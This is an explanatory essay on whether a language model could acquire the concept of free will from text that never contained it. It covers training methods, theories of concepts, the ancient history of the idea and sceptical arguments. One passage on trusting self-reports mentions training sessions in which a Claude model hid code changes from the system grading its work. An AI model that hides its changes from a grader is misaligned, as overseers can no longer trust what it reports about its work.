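# Can a language model acquire a concept, such as free will, that its training text never contained?

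## What the question asks

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous body of human writing and uses them to produce new text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When someone asks a current model what free will is, it produces a respectable answer: free will is the power to make choices that are really one's own, philosophers disagree about whether such a power could exist in a world where earlier events fix later ones, and blame and punishment seem to depend on it. It can also answer an objection or make up an example on request.

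This fluency does not show where the understanding came from, or whether "understanding" is the right word. People have argued about free will for about two thousand years, and a model's training text (all the writing it learns from) includes much of what they wrote. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). That is roughly the length of 75 million novels. The sources included crawls of the public web, licensed collections, physical texts, the output of other AI models and conversations that users had agreed to share. Millière and Buckner (2024) remark in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a student who copies an answer key found online will also do well on the test, and the mark would be poor evidence that the student is intelligent.

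The question is whether a language model could acquire the concept of free will from text in which nobody explained free will, argued about it or took it for granted. Some people think it obviously could not, because models only repeat or recombine human ideas. To judge that, it helps to know how a model produces a sentence and what would count as having a concept.

### How a language model is made

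A model starts as a neural network, which is made of many simple, connected calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Most of its training is next-token prediction. The program assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of real text, then compares those probabilities with the actual next token.

Given the text "She didn't have to lie, she could have told the", the program might assign a probability of 90% to "truth", 4% to "police" and almost zero to "banana" (the figures are invented). The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to the actual next token. If that token is "truth", the penalty is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If it is "police", the penalty is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Training repeats this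 process over trillions of tokens. To write new text, the trained model repeatedly predicts the next token, picks a likely one and adds it to the text. Tokens need not be meaningful units. Millière and Buckner note that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics".

The example also suggests why this question is awkward. The sentence about lying never mentions free will, but a program that predicts its ending well has learned something about what people say a person could have done.

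Developers call this first stage pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further on example questions with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can be based on human preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, on whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning also trains many recent models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

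In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters bring their own ideas about choice and blame, so a developer who removed the concept of free will from the pretraining text could accidentally reintroduce it. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers lets a model improve without copying anyone's solution. It would therefore be a mistake to argue that a model can only predict tokens because it learned by predicting them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy". The argument leaves out post-training and treats the task a system was trained on as a full description of what the system does.

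That leaves the prompt, the text a user types in. It doesn't change the stored weights, but it can supply new material for the length of a conversation. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues point out that models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt even when the pattern never occurred in training. They show mathematically that, in the standard building block of these models, adding such context has the same effect as a small temporary change to some of the weights. A prompt can also give an old word a new sense. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on how prompts affect a model's internal representations, gives the example of a company that launches a product called "strawberry". After reading the announcement, a model should stop treating the word as the name of a fruit.

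It is less clear how much a prompt can teach a model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that openly available models often represented new meanings internally but failed to use them, and that even the strongest commercial reasoning models tested could not use them reliably. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompting mainly as a way to activate what a model has already learned in pretraining. It warns that a model trained on text with no Inuktitut will translate the language badly however the request is worded. Explaining free will in the prompt may or may not be enough to give a model the concept, but it would spoil a test of whether the model could acquire the concept without an explanation.

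### What counts as having a concept

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts and sets out rival accounts of what they are. On the account most common in cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation, a little like a word in an inner language. On another, a concept is an ability, so having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The ability account is more useful here because experimenters can test abilities. In this report, a concept is whatever lets someone sort cases, draw inferences and explain, whether or not they have a word for it.

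The last clause is contentious, since some philosophers hold that a creature without language has no concepts. Evidence from animals makes that hard to accept. Some birds hide food in thousands of places and fetch the perishable items first. If they have stolen food before, they also move their own stores when another bird has watched them hide it. Whatever we call it, the thing that guides them sorts cases and supports inferences without words.

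Under that definition, we can distinguish four achievements that people often confuse. The most basic is recognizing the term. A model recognizes "free will" if it predicts the term near "determinism" and does not confuse it with a legal will. The next is repeating a definition, such as that free will is the ability to have chosen otherwise.

Applying the concept of free will takes more. Suppose a cashier hands over the till money at gunpoint, a nurse skips a safety check because she wants to leave early, and a man gambles away his savings while taking a drug that, unknown to him, causes compulsive gambling. Someone who can apply the concept will say which of these people deserve blame and why, and will judge the gambler differently if they learn that his doctor had warned him about this effect.

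The last achievement is derivation, which means arriving at the concept unaided. A model's training text might describe people and what they did but never treat a choice as up to the chooser. The model would have derived the concept of free will, whether or not it had a name for it, if it worked out that some actions were open to a person in a way that others were not, and used this to explain why a person might be held responsible for one action and excused for another. Derivation differs from recognition, which means grasping a concept once somebody has explained it.

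A language model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it, though in people the two abilities usually go together. Someone who can say what a haiku is can normally recognise one, which is why exams can test understanding by asking for definitions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it misjudged whether examples fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, where random guessing would be wrong half the time. It failed about 40% of the time when it had to produce an example or repair one. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled in a line that did not rhyme.

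Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a related gap between judging whether an answer is acceptable and listing the acceptable answers. With both models' reasoning switched off, the gap on the simplest tasks had shrunk to 8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 26 for GPT-5.1. On code, it stayed large for both.

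*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested whether small open models could identify a character's state of mind and then predict what the character would do. Llama-3.1-8B got the state of mind right 99.4% of the time but the behaviour right only 28.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2%, recovering much of the ability that had seemed to be missing. A model that answers a case about blame badly may therefore still have more of the concept than its answer suggests.

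A model that arrives at an idea may still be unable to use it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested whether three leading models could work out the law of an invented physics, in which quantities in four very different domains all decay at the same rate. Claude passed the rule-finding stage in four of five trials, but none of the 15 trials across the three models passed the whole test. In a typical failure, a model stated the new law correctly and then calculated with ordinary physics. A model could easily do something similar with free will, arriving at the unfamiliar idea and then reverting to the patterns of its training text.

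Applying a concept correctly does not show that a model derived it, because the training text of any ordinary model contains countless examples of the concept being applied, in sources such as court reports, advice columns, and novels in which characters are blamed for their choices. Test questions, however good, cannot distinguish derivation from memory unless the experimenter also controls the training text. Some experiments therefore remove a concept from the text before training begins.

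### Free will, determinism and compatibilism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) calls free will "a significant kind of control over one's actions". The concept is that people's choices are up to them, so that they could have chosen otherwise and can be held responsible.

Suppose Tom promises to collect his sister from the station but doesn't come. If he stayed at home because he was enjoying a film, she will be angry with him, and most people would think her anger justified. If a car knocked him off his bicycle on the way, she won't be angry with him. The difference is that staying at home was up to him. Courts make a similar distinction. The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, contrasts a planned crime, which a judge attributes to the offender's free will, with harm that a sleepwalker does by accident.

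Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, those laws and the state of the world long before Tom was born already settled that he would watch the film to the end. It is then hard to see how he could have gone to the station, and therefore how his sister's anger is fair. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, but they disagree about how, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains. Some say that Tom could have gone in the sense that matters, since nothing stood in his way and he would have gone if he had wanted to. Others say that responsibility never required the ability to do otherwise.

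A model could have the concept without settling this dispute, since the two sides must share the concept to disagree about it. The model would need the distinction that Tom's sister draws, and preferably some grasp of why determinism seems to threaten that distinction.

Somebody must have been the first to draw the philosophical version of that distinction, without having read it anywhere. Historians still argue over whether it was the Stoic Epictetus or, some three centuries later, Augustine. But both men had made choices and blamed their neighbours all their lives. Free will seems unlike purgatory in this respect, because people learn about purgatory from books and sermons and would presumably never think of it otherwise. Much of the dispute is about whether a program that has only text is in the position of Epictetus or of someone who has never heard a sermon.

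### Two questions to keep apart from this one

Whether AI systems have free will is a separate question. List proposes that anything has free will if it acts on goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its own beliefs and desires or something that works like them. According to Neuroscience News, the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied similar conditions to two agents that run on language models, one that plays Minecraft and one fictional killer drone, and concluded that both meet them. Neither List's conditions nor Martela's conclusion requires a system to know what free will is, so the Minecraft agent could meet the conditions without being able to say anything about free will. A model could also understand the concept perfectly and still lack free will.

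Consciousness is also a separate question, at least at first. We can ask whether a model sorts cases, draws inferences and explains things without first deciding whether it has experiences. It may be true that nobody can really grasp free will without having felt what it is like to hesitate between two options, but that is a claim about where this particular concept comes from, and it needs its own argument.

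### Why the answer matters

If models can work only with concepts that people have already put into words, they may combine them in surprising ways, but people will have to supply any new concept that progress requires. Models that can derive concepts do not have this limit, and people may have to deal with ideas that nobody has thought of before. Free will is a demanding test case because answers can be checked only against human opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reasoning models have made significant progress in areas such as mathematics and logic puzzles, where each step can be checked. No program can check whether a model has understood what it means for a choice to be up to someone.

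The answer also affects how far we should trust what models say about themselves. A model would probably write "I could have answered differently" whether or not it was true, because people have often written sentences like that about themselves. Anthropic (2026) says it post-trains its models to behave in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and training of that kind can also affect how a model describes itself.

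Some self-reports can be checked. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of training sessions in which a Claude model had hidden code changes from the automated system that graded its work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, which Anthropic could calculate because it had the records. There is no such record to check when a model says it had a choice. That claim would carry more weight if the model had never read a human making it.

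## What the concept of free will is made of, and what would have to be removed

Keeping a concept out of a model's training text requires first deciding what the concept consists of. This is hard for free will, because people blame, excuse, promise and regret in almost everything they write. History helps a little, since most historians of ancient philosophy now think that the Greeks argued about guilt for centuries without the concept of free will, and that later writers built it from existing ideas.

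### Blame without free will

In the *Iliad*, Agamemnon starts a disastrous quarrel with his best fighter. He later says he was not at fault, because Zeus had robbed him of his wits, but he still offers generous compensation. Carlo Natali, who traces Greek ideas of responsibility from Homer to Aristotle in the philosophy journal Argumenta (2025), finds that the Homeric poems already have words for being at fault and for acting willingly, but none for the will, meaning a part of the mind separate from both reasoning and desire.

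Plato thought that nobody does wrong willingly, since wrongdoers are mistaken about what is good for them, but he still held them responsible. Agamemnon and Plato both had the ideas of cause, blame and willingness, but connected them in ways that seem wrong to a modern reader.

Aristotle's version looks more familiar. He counted an action as voluntary if it started in the person and the person knew the relevant circumstances, so a man carried off by the wind does not act voluntarily. He also adopted the everyday phrase "up to us", which Greeks used for things in their power, such as a prisoner or a victory. He wrote that when acting is up to us, not acting is too. The scholar W. D. Ross concluded that Aristotle shared the ordinary person's belief in free will but had not thought hard enough about it.

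Frede (2011), in *A Free Will*, rejects that conclusion. He separates two beliefs that Ross treated as one. The first is the ordinary belief that we are sometimes responsible for what we do, because nobody forced us and we wanted to do it. The second is the belief in free will, which philosophers introduced to explain the first. Aristotle held only the ordinary belief. Suppose someone who has given up sweets eats one. On Aristotle's account, appetite can move the person directly, without the moment of decision that a modern reader imagines, and the deeper explanation is a failure of training that may go back years. Aristotle also thought that animals and small children act voluntarily, though they make no choices in his sense.

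### When the concept appeared

Frede's candidate for the first person with a notion of free will is Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher born in the first century CE. For Frede, such a notion must include a will, which is an ability to make the choices that cause our actions, and that will must be free, so that nothing outside us can stop it from making the choices a good life requires.

The Stoics already had most of the idea of a will. They held that an impression, such as the thought that it would be good to eat, leads an adult to act only if the adult's mind assents to it. The idea of freedom came from politics, where a free man was a citizen rather than a slave or a tyrant's subject. In late antiquity, people also feared cosmic tyrants, including planetary gods who ran human lives for their own purposes. Epictetus's answer was that not even God can force a free will.

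Epictetus's notion of free will is odd by modern standards. He thought only a wise person has it, because the rest of us have enslaved ourselves to money, food or reputation. It also doesn't require an open future, since the Stoics thought God had planned everything down to the smallest detail. Blackson (2025) objects in *Epictetus, the Early Stoics, and Frede's Argument* that Frede misidentifies what Epictetus thought people choose.

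Susanne Bobzien argues that the modern *problem* of free will could not have arisen before the second century CE, because it depended on several unrelated developments that could not have come together earlier. Powers (2023), in *Determinism and Freedom*, a review of her collected essays, describes the problem as how people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world if responsibility requires that they could have acted otherwise. Earlier philosophers had mostly asked how a person could be the real cause of an action and not just something the action passed through. The earliest surviving discussion of the modern problem is by Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote in about 200 CE. He thought that a person could choose either way even if everything, including the person's state of mind, were exactly the same.

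Bobzien and Frede disagree less than the dates they give for the origin of the concept of free will suggest. In her review of his book, Bobzien (2012) accepts that Epictetus was the first to join freedom to the will. But in the *Introduction* to her essays, she rejects the assumption that philosophers have been discussing one continuous problem since antiquity.

Some evidence points to an earlier date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, the sceptic Carneades argued in the second century BCE that our actions are in our power only if we can make things turn out otherwise, and that an unbroken chain of natural causes would rule this out. This is very close to the modern problem. Frede replies that Carneades still had no notion of a will or of freedom, which matters if the concept of free will has to include them.

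Dihle (1982), in *The Theory of Will in Classical Antiquity*, sets a more demanding standard, requiring a will independent of both the intellect and the emotions. He finds it in Augustine, writing around 400 CE. A 2025 review of Evgenia Moiseeva's *La notion de volonté dans les écrits de saint Augustin* mentions a favourite text for this reading, in which Augustine imagines two people, alike in mind and body, who see the same beautiful body and react differently. If their beliefs and feelings are the same, only the will seems left to explain the difference. According to a 2011 review of *A Free Will*, Dihle traced the idea to the God of the Old Testament, who does as he pleases whether or not it seems reasonable to us, to fourth-century disputes about the Trinity, and to the Latin language. Frede thought Augustine had mostly adopted the Stoic view.

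So the date depends on what someone means by the concept. If it requires only that choices be up to the chooser, Aristotle had a good deal of it, though scholars disagree about how much. Natali takes Aristotle's remark about acting and not acting to mean that a person really can do either. Bobzien argues in two papers that the remark does not show that Aristotle believed in free choice of that kind.

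Aristotle also wrote, in a different work, that everything would happen of necessity if every event had a cause of the right kind reaching back into the past. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never asked whether people could be responsible if causes determined everything. A model trained on text like his would have to connect the ideas of responsibility and causal necessity on its own, which would be a real achievement, though a smaller one than inventing those ideas.

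### How children come by it

Frede's ordinary belief is much harder to keep out of a text than the theories of Epictetus or Augustine, and it appears early in life. In *The Folk Psychology of Free Will*, Shaun Nichols (2004) showed young children a ball resting on the sliding lid of a box. When the lid opened, the ball fell to the bottom. The children also watched a person reach in and touch the bottom. Nichols asked whether the ball and the person each had to do what they did or could have done something else. Nearly all the children said that the person could have done something else and the ball could not.

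The belief changes as children grow. In *Developing Intuitions about Free Will between Ages Four and Six*, Tamar Kushnir and colleagues (2015) found that four-year-olds thought people could do otherwise when nothing prevented them. But the four-year-olds tended to deny that anyone could choose to act against a strong desire, while six-year-olds more often said that people could. The older children seem to have something closer to what Frede calls a will.

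Culture also affects children's concept of choice. *A Comparison of American and Nepalese Children's Concepts of Freedom of Choice and Social Constraint* (Chernyak, Kushnir and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with children aged four to eleven in the United States and Nepal. In both countries, children of all ages said that people can choose to follow their preferences and cannot choose to do the impossible. Younger children in both countries also thought that social obligations limit what a person can choose, but older American children were less likely to think so. The two groups therefore shared the basic distinction, but children partly learned which things take away a choice.

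Adults in different countries also give similar answers about determinism. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2010), in *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, described two universes to students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. In the first, earlier events completely cause everything, including human decisions, while in the second, human decisions are an exception. Most students in each place, from about two thirds in Hong Kong to more than four fifths in India, thought that our universe resembles the second. Roughly two thirds to three quarters said that nobody in the first universe could be fully morally responsible. Because the researchers explained the contrast before asking about it, the study shows that students in four places recognise the problem when they hear it, but not whether any of them would have thought of it themselves.

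These studies don't show what a learner could get from text alone, because they can't distinguish what children learn by hearing about choices from what they learn by making them. A four-year-old has never read Augustine on free will, but has probably heard "you didn't have to hit him" many times. The same child has also wanted two things at once and picked one.

### The ingredients

The concept of free will can be analyzed without using its name. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen recommends dropping the phrase "free will". He thinks it has one clear everyday use, in "she signed of her own free will", which means only that nobody threatened her. In his view, philosophers have given it so many other meanings that it has become meaningless. He replaces the old problem with two questions. If determinism is true, is someone who is deciding between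 two courses of action ever able to take either? If not, is anything ever anyone's fault?

Those questions, together with the history, suggest seven ingredients. The examples below are ordinary sentences, and none of them mentions free will.

| Ingredient | What it contributes | A sentence that conveys it |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | More than one thing could happen next | "The path forks at the mill." |
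| Choosing | A person settles which it will be | "She thought it over and went left." |
| Ability | Doing something is in a person's power | "He can swim." |
| Causes | Earlier events bring about later ones | "The frost split the pipe." |
| Blame | People hold a bad result against someone | "It's your fault we missed the train." |
| Excuse | Some fact cancels the blame | "She didn't know the chocolate was poisoned." |
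| Compulsion | Something makes a person do it | "They dragged him onto the boat." |

These seven may not be enough to define free will, and they have to be connected, as when Tom's sister blames him for staying at home but not for being knocked off his bicycle. Determinism adds the worry that every cause works like compulsion. The modern version of that worry also depends on the idea of laws of nature that apply to everything, an idea that Frede says nobody in antiquity had.

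Some of these connections follow from the way people give advice. Van Inwagen imagines that Henry has promised to feed his cat, but goes away and lets it starve. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, he should have done something that he didn't do. But "you should feed the cat" is the right advice only if Henry is able to feed it. Similarly, recommending a restaurant in Paris doesn't help a friend who has two hundred dollars in the bank and asks where to take his date tonight. So the death is Henry's fault only if he was able, at some point, to act otherwise.

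The phrase "at some point" is needed to cover another of van Inwagen's examples, an ambulance driver who has taken so much methamphetamine that he can't remember the address he was given. He couldn't drive to the right house, but most people would blame him because he didn't have to take the drug.

Philosophers who accept Harry Frankfurt's counterexamples would resist the conclusion. In these cases, somebody is ready to interfere if a person decides differently, but never has to. The person could not have done otherwise, but still seems responsible. Van Inwagen replies that if Henry really can't stay at home, even because of a neurosurgeon who never touches him, "you should stay at home" is no longer good advice. Whoever is right, the argument's premises are common in ordinary writing. An advice column can use "should", "can" and "your fault" without ever mentioning free will.

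The words themselves are less reliable signs of the concept. "You could have ended my career" may mean that you nearly did it by accident, or that you had the chance and held back. Only the second meaning bears on free will. A model that learned "could have" mostly from sentences about bridges that could have collapsed would know the phrase but not this second meaning.

### Four degrees of absence

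An experimenter who wants to withhold free will from a model could stop at any of four points. Here is an invented quarrel with everything left in:

> Daniel had promised to bring his sister Nora's van back by six so she could take her stall to the night market, but he came at midnight. "You chose to stay at that party," said Nora. "You could have left." Daniel said everything has a cause, and the causes of his staying went back to before he was born. "Then nobody has free will," said Nora, "and I can't be angry with anyone." Their uncle said free will just means doing what you want when nobody is forcing you. He said Daniel was to blame because nobody had locked him in, but wouldn't have been if the van had broken down.

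**The phrase "free will" is gone.** Nora now says "Then nobody is ever free to choose", and the uncle explains what being free to choose means. The reader loses only the name, because a text can easily convey a concept without naming it. For *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of similar sentences in which a concept was present or absent. "I aim to reach a million followers this year" conveys ambition, though a search for the word "ambition" would miss it, while "I need the followers to see this" does not convey ambition. They then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The probes did much better than chance at almost every stage of the model's processing.

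**The definitions and synonyms are gone.** The uncle no longer explains anything, and Nora says only "Then I can't be angry with anyone." The puzzle remains, because Daniel has mentioned causes to escape blame and Nora has noticed that everybody could do the same. A good reader could work out that her anger is fair only if Daniel had something that his remark about causes calls into doubt. The reader would then have most of the concept and could make up a word for it.

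**The philosophical and religious arguments are gone.** What is left is a family row:

> Daniel had promised to bring his sister's van back by six. He came at midnight. "You chose to stay at that party," said Nora. "You could have left." Their uncle said Daniel was to blame because nobody had locked him in. He wouldn't have blamed Daniel if the van had broken down.

A reader can still tell when blame is fair, and could follow van Inwagen's steps from fault to ability, but nothing here suggests that causes in general are a problem. Aristotle's account goes roughly this far. To discover that problem, the reader would have to take from another source, perhaps a physics textbook, the idea that everything has a cause, and notice that it applies to Daniel.

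**Talk of choice, blame and "could have" is gone.** The promise has to go too, since people promise only what they think they are able to do. The story needs a second incident, or there is nothing to compare:

> Daniel had Nora's van. At six she stood waiting beside her stall while Daniel danced at a party. The door was open. He came at midnight, and Nora shouted at him. In July her neighbour had the van. It broke down on the hill, and he came at midnight. Nora gave him soup.

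Nora reacted differently the two times, although the delay was the same. A reader might guess that her reaction depends on what caused the delay, or that she dislikes parties, or that she likes her neighbour. Thousands of similar stories could settle which guess is right, if people in them shouted at those who had stayed for another drink and gave soup to those who had been ill or robbed. The reader could then sort cases by predicting who gets soup, but might not conclude that Daniel could have left, because the text describes only what happened. The open door seems important to us because we already imagine Daniel walking through it, so people who have the concept of free will are poor judges of how much of it a passage contains.

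### The removal dilemma

If an experimenter removes only the phrase "free will" and its definitions, a model's ability to explain free will is little evidence that it acquired the concept by itself, because most of the concept was still in its training text, in quarrels like Nora's. Removing the arguments about free will as well makes a better test, but only of whether the model can discover the problem. It would still learn from novels and court reports the difference between choosing to stay at a party and having a car break down on a hill.

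Going further means removing far more than moral talk. Recipes offer a choice of butter or oil. Chess commentators write that White could have taken the knight. Contracts, apologies, safety manuals and bus timetables are full of "may", "must", "unless" and "instead". Without all of this, the remaining language would have almost no way to describe something that was possible but did not happen. A model trained on it might fail to explain free will only because it had learned so little language. The experimenter also couldn't ask it whether Daniel could have left, because the question uses the removed words. Teaching the model those words first would teach it much of the concept.

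An experimenter could avoid this problem by removing less of the concept and making a smaller claim about what the model derived. The training text might keep talk of alternatives for dice, weather and chess pieces, but omit it for people, along with talk of blame and excuse. Someone could then still put the question to the model in language it had learned. If the model began to treat a person's actions as open in a way that the fall of a die is not, and used this to explain why Nora shouted at one man and fed the other, it would have derived the part of the concept that concerns people. It would already have had the idea of an alternative from the text about dice, weather and chess. Separating sentences about people from sentences about dice across trillions of words is a problem of test design.

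## The argument that a model can explain only what people have written

People who doubt that a model could derive the concept of free will often have something like this argument in mind:

1. Everything a language model can do comes from its training text.
2. A system like that can only repeat or recombine the ideas in the text.
3. Free will is not a recombination of other ideas.
4. So a model that had never read about free will could not explain it.

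The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "recombine" means the same thing throughout. The argument combines several people's views, and nobody discussed below defends all of it. Some deny that a model understands even its training text. Others think only that current models are the wrong kind of machine for discovering anything.

### Lovelace's objection

The oldest version of this argument predates machines that learn from text. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

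The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace was describing one machine on the evidence she had, which did not rule out a machine that thinks for itself. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't just grow from a seed planted by teaching. He added that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out what his own instructions would lead to. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. That assumption would be a mistake about free will too, because an ordinary family row may contain every premise of van Inwagen's argument from fault to ability, but a reader still has to put them together to reach the conclusion.

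Turing also compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile it starts a chain reaction. He thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea given to them produces, on average, less than one idea in return. He thought a few others could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do that too, and admitted that he had no very convincing argument that it could.

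Lovelace's objection doesn't apply directly to language models, because nobody writes instructions telling a model how to explain free will. A modern version has to be about the training text instead of instructions.

### An octopus that knows only words

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window opened. They argue that no amount of text will supply the intents to a system that has only the expressions.

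"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which knows no English but is very good at statistics, taps the underwater cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but A accepts its reply, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

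Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears. A defender of the octopus argument could say that these models were trained on more text about bears. But Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep thinking of new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument assumes that a system without meaning has to memorise its replies. A model might instead learn patterns general enough to cover messages that were not in its training text.

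Even if the octopus argument works, it doesn't tell us much about whether a model can acquire a concept missing from its training text. It implies that a model could not understand free will even after reading every philosopher who wrote about it, so removing their work from the training text would make no difference. The argument also depends heavily on connecting words to objects. Millière and Buckner distinguish inferential competence, such as giving definitions and drawing conclusions, from referential competence, such as recognising a chair as a chair. The octopus clearly lacks referential competence. But nobody can point to free will as they can to a coconut, and most of what people do with the concept is inferential.

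One common reply to the octopus argument does not help with a concept that the training text never contained. The reply is that people can refer to things they have never seen because someone in their community has seen them, and some philosophers think a model can inherit this ability from the community's writing. This may explain how a model could refer to coconuts, but if the writing never contained a concept, there would be nothing to inherit.

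Bender and Koller make a more useful concession. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to run a program. They think it would fail, because the code alone doesn't show what programs do. But they accept that some of the code is unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. A learner equipped to recognise these tests could work out some of what Java means. Stories about blame are a little like unit tests, since they record what someone did, what led to it and how other people reacted. The stories about Nora's van have this form even with all talk of choice removed.

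### Rewards, tools and prompts

The argument assumes that everything a model can do comes from its training text, which is false of the models most people use. Bender and Koller restrict their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and accept that other kinds of data could teach a system some meaning. Post-training adds rewards, and Millière and Buckner describe an argument that human ratings connect a model's answers to the world, because the raters judge them by a standard outside the text. A model that can run programs gets results that may not be in its training text, and a prompt can explain free will to a model whose training text lacked the concept.

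Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, so a million of them would fill at most an eighth of a megabyte, which is less than the text of most novels. But rewards can achieve a lot when the learner comes up with the things to be rewarded. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and human players now study its strategies. It could learn this way because every game had a result to reward, and philosophy has no equivalent.

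A defender of the argument can repair the premise by adding rewards, tools and prompts to the list of sources. The defender can then ask what happens if the concept of free will is missing from all of them.

A bigger problem is that an idea can "come from" a source that doesn't state it. A theorem comes from the axioms of geometry even if nobody has written it down. A model's abilities depend on both its training text and how it learns from that text, so the argument needs a reason to think that this kind of learning can only repeat and recombine.

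### Parrots and printing presses

In 2021, Bender and other researchers called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known name for the sceptical view. The phrase describes a system that strings words together according to probability without understanding what they mean. Millière and Buckner point out that the comparison underrates parrots, which can learn abstract concepts.

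The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors have a different reason for doubting that models originate ideas. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a model does something similar for text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is relying on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

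People perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their ideas about it and set themselves new goals. On this view, language models are cultural technologies, like libraries, that spread the results. As Farrell and colleagues put it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." It would therefore be a mistake to ask whether a model or a library is clever enough to discover free will.

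They accept that an artificial system could in principle innovate, since human brains do. But they argue that large models are the wrong kind of system and that making them bigger won't change this. They also think that models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual person could see, which is more than a library does with its books. If one of those patterns were a distinction that nobody had yet drawn, finding it would seem to count as a discovery.

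### Two meanings of "recombine"

Language models do more than recombine ideas in the narrow sense of rearranging pieces of existing text. In a 2023 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers showed GPT-4 a text-based game written in the programming language Python and asked it to write a new game about a different everyday task. Its program ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when it was given the error messages and could try again. Code put together without regard to how the pieces interact would rarely run at all, so the result is decent evidence that GPT-4 was doing more than rearranging text. Millière and Buckner treat it as only very tentative evidence that GPT-4 represented how the objects in the game behave.

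A model can do more than rearrange text and still have limits. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that models extrapolate from statistical expectations learned in training, in a direction set by the prompt. They think this explains what models can do without assuming that they either only repeat their training text or are advanced reasoners.

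In a broad sense, recombining includes connecting old ideas in a new way. Models may only recombine in this sense, but people do too. If Frede is right, Epictetus took the idea of assent from earlier Stoics and the idea of freedom from politics, and put them together. Free will would then be a recombination, and the premise that it isn't would be false. Millière and Buckner note that many empiricist philosophers have thought that flexible copying of patterns from experience could be the basis of creativity.

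The argument therefore fails whether "recombine" is read narrowly or widely. Models do more than recombine in the narrow sense, and free will is itself a recombination in the wide sense. A defender of the argument would have to identify something Epictetus did that a language model cannot do. They can't simply say that he acquired a wholly new basic concept, because the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner, human or machine, can do that.

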